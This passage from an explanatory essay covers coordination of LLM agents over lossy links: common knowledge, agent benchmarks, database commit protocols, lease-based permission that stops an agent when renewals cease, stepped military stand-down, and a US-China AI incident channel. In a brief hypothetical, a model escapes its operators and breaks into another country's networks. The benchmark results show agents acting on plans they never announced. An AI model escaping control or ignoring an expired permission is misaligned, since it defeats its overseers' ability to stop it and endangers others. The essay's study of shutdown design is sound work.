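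A message that arrives intact may still mean different things to its sender and receiver. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of "set the counter", which leaves the receiving agent to guess which counter and what value. Agents may invent the missing details, or read an instruction not to do something as an instruction to do it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that meaning can also drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step. The generals' story excludes these failures by assuming that a messenger who gets through delivers exactly what the sender meant.

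### Plans that nobody announces

Agents can fail to coordinate even when every message arrives. In *AGENTSNET*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) gave ten models five tasks, using 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Agents could write only to their neighbours, for a fixed number of rounds. The tasks included electing one leader and dividing into groups so that no two neighbours shared a group.

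Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In other cases, an agent chose a strategy in its private reasoning and followed it to the end without telling its neighbours. Agents also tended to believe their neighbours, even when the neighbours were wrong about the network. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 80% of the problems. In a separate test of Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell almost to zero with 100 agents.

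More rounds of messages can help agents that still have to work out a plan. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used the dining philosophers problem, in which five diners share five forks and each needs two to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents got stuck in 90% of games without messages and in 87% with one round of messages before each move, with 30 games in each condition. With three rounds, they did not get stuck in any of 20 games.

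In a single simultaneous round of messages, the diners can announce their intentions but can't change them in response to one another. Extra rounds let them agree on who goes first. In the electronic mail game, by contrast, the plan is obvious from the start, so extra messages can only confirm earlier ones. A fixed rule about which fork to take first also prevented every deadlock, without any messages.

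Stronger models seem better at giving a partner the information it needs. In *AsymPuzl*, two agents each see part of a puzzle. GPT-5 and Claude-4.0 reliably solved it by exchanging all their information in two turns, while weaker models often ignored their partner's messages. But Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes a test of pairs of agents on more than 650 programming tasks and attributes their failures to weak social intelligence rather than poor coding.

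### More like people than like Rubinstein's players

These agents generally resemble ordinary people more than Rubinstein's players. They act on a single word, follow what others seem to be doing and sometimes keep trusting a player who has betrayed them four times. The collapse in the told ring looks more like Rubinstein's result, but an unseen player and a suggestive question were enough to make the agents wary, without a long chain of reasoning about each other's knowledge. But Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, report that LLMs are more volatile than people and more biased toward action when they coordinate in groups.

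More reasoning has shown little sign of changing this so far. In Grötschla and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 69% of the problems without its extended "thinking" mode and 68% with it. Thinking helped it divide agents into groups but seemed to make it slightly worse at pairing them up. In the stag hunt, the reasoning model o1-preview behaved like GPT-4o. Neither comparison involved lost messages, so neither tested whether an agent that thinks for longer would start to follow Rubinstein's induction.

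Researchers could test this by setting L above M and comparing how agents respond to a single unconfirmed message and to endless automatic confirmations, at several levels of reasoning effort. Rubinstein's players could act on the single message but would ignore any number of confirmed ones, whereas ordinary people would probably act in both cases, at least at first. The researchers would also have to disguise the game, because a model that recognized it might give the textbook answer.

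## How can AI agents negotiate or stand down over a lossy channel?

People who deploy AI agents on a lossy link are still bound by the generals' theorem, but they can choose what the agents have to do together, and most tasks don't require the agents to act at the same instant. For example, a buyer and a seller can agree to a deal at different times, and two armies can take a month to demobilize.

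*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goals fail to cooperate, from conflict and collusion. The methods below mainly address miscoordination and help less against an agent that intends to cheat.

### Does it have to happen at the same moment?

Halpern and Moses treat common knowledge as a state in which everyone knows the fact and knows that they are all in that state. They get three weaker versions by changing when everyone has to know.

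In the first version, called ε-common knowledge, everyone comes to know within a fixed window of time. Here ε is the length of that window, not a loss rate. The processors R2 and D2, whose message took either no time or one second, have ε-common knowledge as soon as R2 sends the message, so they can act within a second of each other. Eventual common knowledge sets no time limit, so it suits actions that both parties must take sooner or later.

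Timestamped common knowledge uses each party's own clock. Suppose R2's messages take at most two seconds to reach D2, and their clocks differ by at most one second. R2 sends D2 a message timestamped noon. When either processor's clock shows three seconds past noon, that processor knows that the message has arrived and that the other will know this too when its own clock shows the same time. Many real protocols run in numbered phases, and "the end of phase 2" can replace a clock reading.

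Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, do without a set time by tying each party's knowledge to an event that party notices. Suppose a carrier pigeon takes seven or eight hours but always arrives. When the sender releases it, she knows that the note will arrive. When the recipient reads the note, he knows that she knew this. She also knew, when she released the pigeon, that he would know it, and so on without end.

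In the main example, two generals want to attack at sundown and need at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who takes between one and two hours to reach the other. Neither general has an accurate clock, so they can't gain ordinary common knowledge in time. But the sender can start preparing when the emissary leaves, and the other general can start when the emissary arrives.

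Here is how these versions fare on different links:

| What the agents need | Delivery within a known time | Certain delivery, no limit on delay | Messages may get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both act at the same instant | Only with a shared clock or an exact delay | No | No |
| Both act within a fixed time of each other | Yes | No | No |
| Both act when their own clocks show a set time | Yes, if the clocks roughly agree | No | No |
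| Both act sooner or later | Yes | Yes | No |
| One acts on sending, the other on receiving | Yes | Yes | No |
| B never acts before A | Yes | Yes | Yes, but B may never act |

The last column applies to anything the agents would not do if every message failed. Halpern and Moses prove that if a fact isn't eventual common knowledge when every message fails, it can't become so however many messages get through. Even if confirmations go on forever and the agents reach each level of "everyone knows that everyone knows" at some point, they never have eventual common knowledge of the fact.

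Gonczarowski and Moses's version requires that, in every possible course of events, either both events happen or neither does. A message that may get lost doesn't meet this condition, so their version does not arise in the electronic mail game. For agents who can bear some risk, Gonczarowski and Moses suggest common p-belief tied to the same two events.

The last row of the table is the useful one on a lossy link. *Probable Approximate Coordination* (Livshits and Moses, 2023) studies agents who must act in a fixed order, where acting at the same time counts as being in order. If each agent waits for a message from the one before, nobody acts too early, but 99 agents take about 99 seconds when messages take a second on average. If the agents share a clock, a supervisor can instead message all of them at once, and they can act together 12 seconds later, when all 99 messages have arrived with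 probability 0.999.

The faster method relies on every message eventually arriving. With 10% loss, the chance that all 99 agents would hear the news is about 3 in 100,000. The chain would usually break too, but safely, because the agents after the break never act. So if one of two agents can safely act alone, it should go first, and the other should act only after hearing that it has.

### How databases live with the problem

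Databases face something like the generals' problem whenever money has to leave one bank's records and enter another's. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe the classic solution, two-phase commit:

1. A coordinator asks every site whether it is ready to record the transaction.
2. A site that is ready makes a permanent note of this and answers "prepared". After that it can't back out by itself.
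3. If every site answers "prepared", the coordinator decides to commit and tells them all. If an answer takes too long, it cancels the transaction.

By letting sites wait, the protocol ensures that one never commits while another cancels. The generals must either attack at dawn or stay in camp, but a prepared site can keep its records locked until it hears the decision. If the coordinator crashes after all the sites have answered, they are stuck, because they can't tell whether it decided to commit or cancel. One site may also commit while another waits forever on a dead link. Gray and Lamport therefore require progress only when enough of the network works for long enough.

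Three-phase commit adds a round to prevent this. The coordinator first tells the sites that everyone is prepared, and orders them to commit only after they have all acknowledged that message. If the coordinator then crashes, the sites can check which messages each of them received. If any site did not receive the message that everyone was prepared, no site can have committed yet, so they can safely cancel. But this assumes that a site which misses a deadline has crashed. If the network has split instead, one half may commit while the other cancels.

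Replacing a coordinator can leave two machines that both claim to be in charge, and Gray and Lamport complain that a standard textbook never explains what a site should do then. Their own protocol, Paxos Commit, uses 2F + 1 coordinators and keeps going as long as a majority (F + 1) of them work. With five coordinators, for example, it can survive the loss of two. Any two majorities share a member, so separate groups can't reach opposite decisions.

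Two AI agents gain nothing by voting between themselves, because a majority of two requires both votes. They would need a third party that each can reach, and even then an agent cut off from the other two would have to wait.

### Permission that runs out

An agent that stops waiting after a timeout still doesn't know what the other side has done. Under the 2025 specifications of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools, a program whose request has gone unanswered for too long should send a cancellation notice and stop waiting. The notice gets no reply and may arrive after the work is finished, so a program that requested a payment to a supplier can't tell whether the supplier was paid.

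*Leases* (Cary Gray, not Jim Gray, and Cheriton, 1989) describes a safer way to handle unanswered messages when computers keep their own copies of shared files. A lease lets a computer rely on its copy for a fixed term. Failures then cause delays but not incorrect results, and short leases keep the delays short. According to a reader's study notes on the paper, a server that wants to change a file must either get the leaseholder's permission or wait for the lease to run out. The notes also list terms of about ten seconds and a requirement that the computers' clocks nearly agree.

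The same device could stop an AI agent. Suppose an agent may work only until ten minutes after the time written on the latest renewal it has received, and its operators send a renewal every minute. To stop the agent, they stop sending renewals. Ten minutes after the last one, plus a few seconds for any difference between the clocks, they know that its permission has run out. This method doesn't need any message to arrive, whereas an order to stop could get lost. If 10% of renewals get lost independently, the agent would stop by accident only after nine losses in a row, and any given nine renewals have a one-in-a-billion chance of all being lost. The method does depend on the agent obeying when its time is up.

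Two agents can monitor each other in a similar way. Halpern and Moses describe a protocol in which R2 and D2 have perfectly synchronized clocks and send each other an "OK" at regular intervals, say once a minute. Each agent sends its next "OK" only if all the earlier ones from the other arrived on time. If one of R2's messages is lost, D2 notices within a minute and stops sending, so R2 notices a minute later. The two therefore have windowed common knowledge that a message was lost, though they could never have windowed common knowledge that every message arrived.

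Two agents on a lossy link can guarantee that they will both stop within a minute of each other, even though they can't guarantee that they will start an action together.

The protocol is too sensitive to lost messages to use as it stands. With 10% loss in each direction, it would last only about five minutes on average. The agents could instead give up after nine misses in a row, but then one of them might stop up to nine minutes before the other.

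### Standing down in steps

Suppose AI agents A and B, on opposite sides of a border, each control ten missile batteries, and both governments want them to stand down. L is the loss to a side that has shut down all its batteries while the other has shut down none.

The simplest plan is for A to shut down everything and send B the news three times. B shuts down as soon as any copy arrives. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of being lost, all three are lost once in a thousand attempts on average.

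That figure is badly wrong if the link can fail. Suppose the link is dead on one occasion in a hundred and otherwise loses 10% of messages, as before. The first copy then fails with probability 11%, the second with probability 18% if the first has failed, the third with probability 55% if both have failed, and a fourth with probability 92% if all three have failed. Each loss makes it more likely that the link is dead, in which case further copies are useless. All three copies fail about 11 times in a thousand, and even a million copies would all fail ten times in a thousand.

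Splitting the job into steps limits the damage. A shuts down one battery and reports it. On receiving the report, B shuts down one of its own and reports that. A shuts down its second only after hearing from B, and so on. A is never more than one battery worse off, so if all the batteries matter equally it can lose at most about L/10, or L/n with n steps. These are the figures for 10% independent loss, with three copies of every message:

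| | All at once | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Different messages needed | 1 | 19 |
| Chance that both sides finish | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| A's average loss | L/1,000 | About L/1,000 |
| The most A can lose | L | L/10 |

The steps leave A's average loss unchanged, but they replace a rare disaster with a setback that is ten times as likely and a tenth as bad. They help more if the link goes dead or an enemy blocks it, because A can still lose at most L/10. Under Varghese and Lynch's random key with ten rounds, such an enemy has a one-in-ten chance of making one side lose all of L. The average damage is the same, but the steps need no secret key. However, they require a job that the agents can divide, which a surprise attack usually isn't.

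In practice each agent would keep repeating its latest report until the next one arrived, so scattered losses would only slow them down.

Agents that look after their own side should also be willing to take the steps. If a side gains M/n from each completed step, A faces the same odds at each step as with a single unconfirmed message, and should go ahead when the loss rate is below M/(M + L). B can safely follow because the report describes something A has already done.

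This last point fails if A can easily undo the step. Software may be able to unlock a launcher in a second, and if A does this whenever no reply comes, B has to worry about whether its reply got through. Removing a warhead is therefore a better step than changing a setting. The steps may also need to be unequal, since going from one battery to none could be far more dangerous than going from ten to nine.

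### Lapsing into peace or into readiness

The agents also need a rule for when the link goes down for good. They could stay armed only while the regular "OK" messages continue, so that a dead link disarms both. Or they could stay disarmed only while the messages continue, so that a dead link rearms both. Under either rule, the agents switch within about a minute of each other, provided both follow the same one.

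The choice between standing down and going on alert when the link fails should depend mainly on who is likely to cut it. If the rule is to stand down, a government planning an attack can cut the link, wait for the other side's agent to disarm, and order its own to ignore the rule. If the rule is to go on alert, a storm or an outsider who wants a war can trigger it on both sides by breaking the link, just when they can't talk. This is especially dangerous where striking first brings a large advantage.

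A compromise is to freeze. Neither agent disarms further or re-arms, and neither fires unless it detects an actual attack. If the two sides have been standing down in steps, a freeze leaves them at most one battery apart, so it is usually a better default than either extreme. It would be less attractive early on, when both sides still have most of their weapons.

When its permission expires, an AI agent that isn't guarding anything should usually stop acting. An agent that is running a chemical plant should instead start a safe shutdown procedure, since stopping abruptly could be worse than carrying on.

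### When does an offer bind?

Gonczarowski and Moses point out that computers now handle most trades and that the traders confirm them at different times. This does no harm if every message is certain to arrive. On a lossy link, someone is inevitably left in doubt, and the rules of the negotiation determine who.

Suppose one agent offers to sell another 100 hours of computing time for $200. Here are three possible rules:

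| The deal binds when | Who is left in doubt | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer sends an acceptance | The seller | It sells the same hours to somebody else |
| The acceptance reaches the seller | The buyer | It buys a second lot, or goes without |
| The seller's confirmation reaches the buyer | The seller | It holds the hours for a buyer who has gone elsewhere |

Each rule determines whether a deal exists, so either both parties are bound or neither is. Another confirmation only moves the doubt to the other side. The doubt should fall on whichever side can tolerate it more easily. For example, a seller with thousands of spare hours can easily hold 100 of them for a while, but a buyer that needs the hours tonight can't easily wait.

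An expiry time limits how long one side stays in doubt. If an acceptance counts only when it arrives by noon, the seller knows at noon whether it has a deal, but the buyer still doesn't know whether its acceptance arrived.

How a seller should interpret silence depends on whether buyers must reply to refuse an offer. Suppose the buyer has an even chance of wanting the deal, and the offer and the reply each have a 10% chance of being lost. If uninterested buyers don't reply, the seller hears nothing about 60% of the time, and the chance that a silent buyer has accepted is only 8%. If uninterested buyers must say no, the seller hears nothing 19% of the time, and that chance rises to 24%, so the seller should ask again before selling to anyone else.

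Resending an offer is safe only if every offer has its own number. Otherwise an agent that receives three copies of "buy 100 hours" may buy 300. Offers should also state dates in full. Gonczarowski and Moses give the example of a message about the weather "today" that leaves on a rainy Monday and arrives on a sunny Tuesday. An offer at "today's price" could be misread in the same way.

Automatic ultimatums are a particularly bad idea. Suppose an agent announces that it will impose a penalty unless the other side agrees by noon. If 10% of messages are lost in each direction, a side that is willing to agree still suffers the penalty 19% of the time, because either the demand or the answer is lost. Sending each message three times reduces this to 0.2%, but if the link is dead, the penalty is certain.

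### A hotline for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which some people have compared to the Cold War's "red telephone". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported at the time that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

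The two governments describe the agreement in nearly the same words. But in the statements that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, the White House refers to "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council refers to "AI incidents". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the channel was for rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

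For some purposes, a single unconfirmed warning would be enough. Suppose an American model escapes its operators' control and starts breaking into Chinese networks. A message from Washington that this isn't deliberate could help as soon as it arrived, whether or not Washington knew it had arrived. But it would have to reach the people deciding how to respond, unlike the notice about practice depth charges that the captain of B-59 never saw.

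A channel like this also changes what silence means. Suppose Beijing thinks such a break-in is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Without a channel, it has no reason to expect a warning, so silence leaves the odds even. Now suppose there is a channel, and Beijing expects a warning to get through after 90% of accidents and after no attacks. If it hears nothing, it should put the chance of an accident at only about 9%. A warning that gets lost, or that officials delay because nobody has defined a serious incident, could therefore leave both countries worse off than if they had never set up the channel.

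Regular test messages would reduce this danger by revealing a dead link before anyone needed it. Operators on the hotline between Washington and Moscow have long exchanged tests every hour. Tests can't show whether officials would send a warning, so the two governments would also need to agree on what must be reported and how soon.
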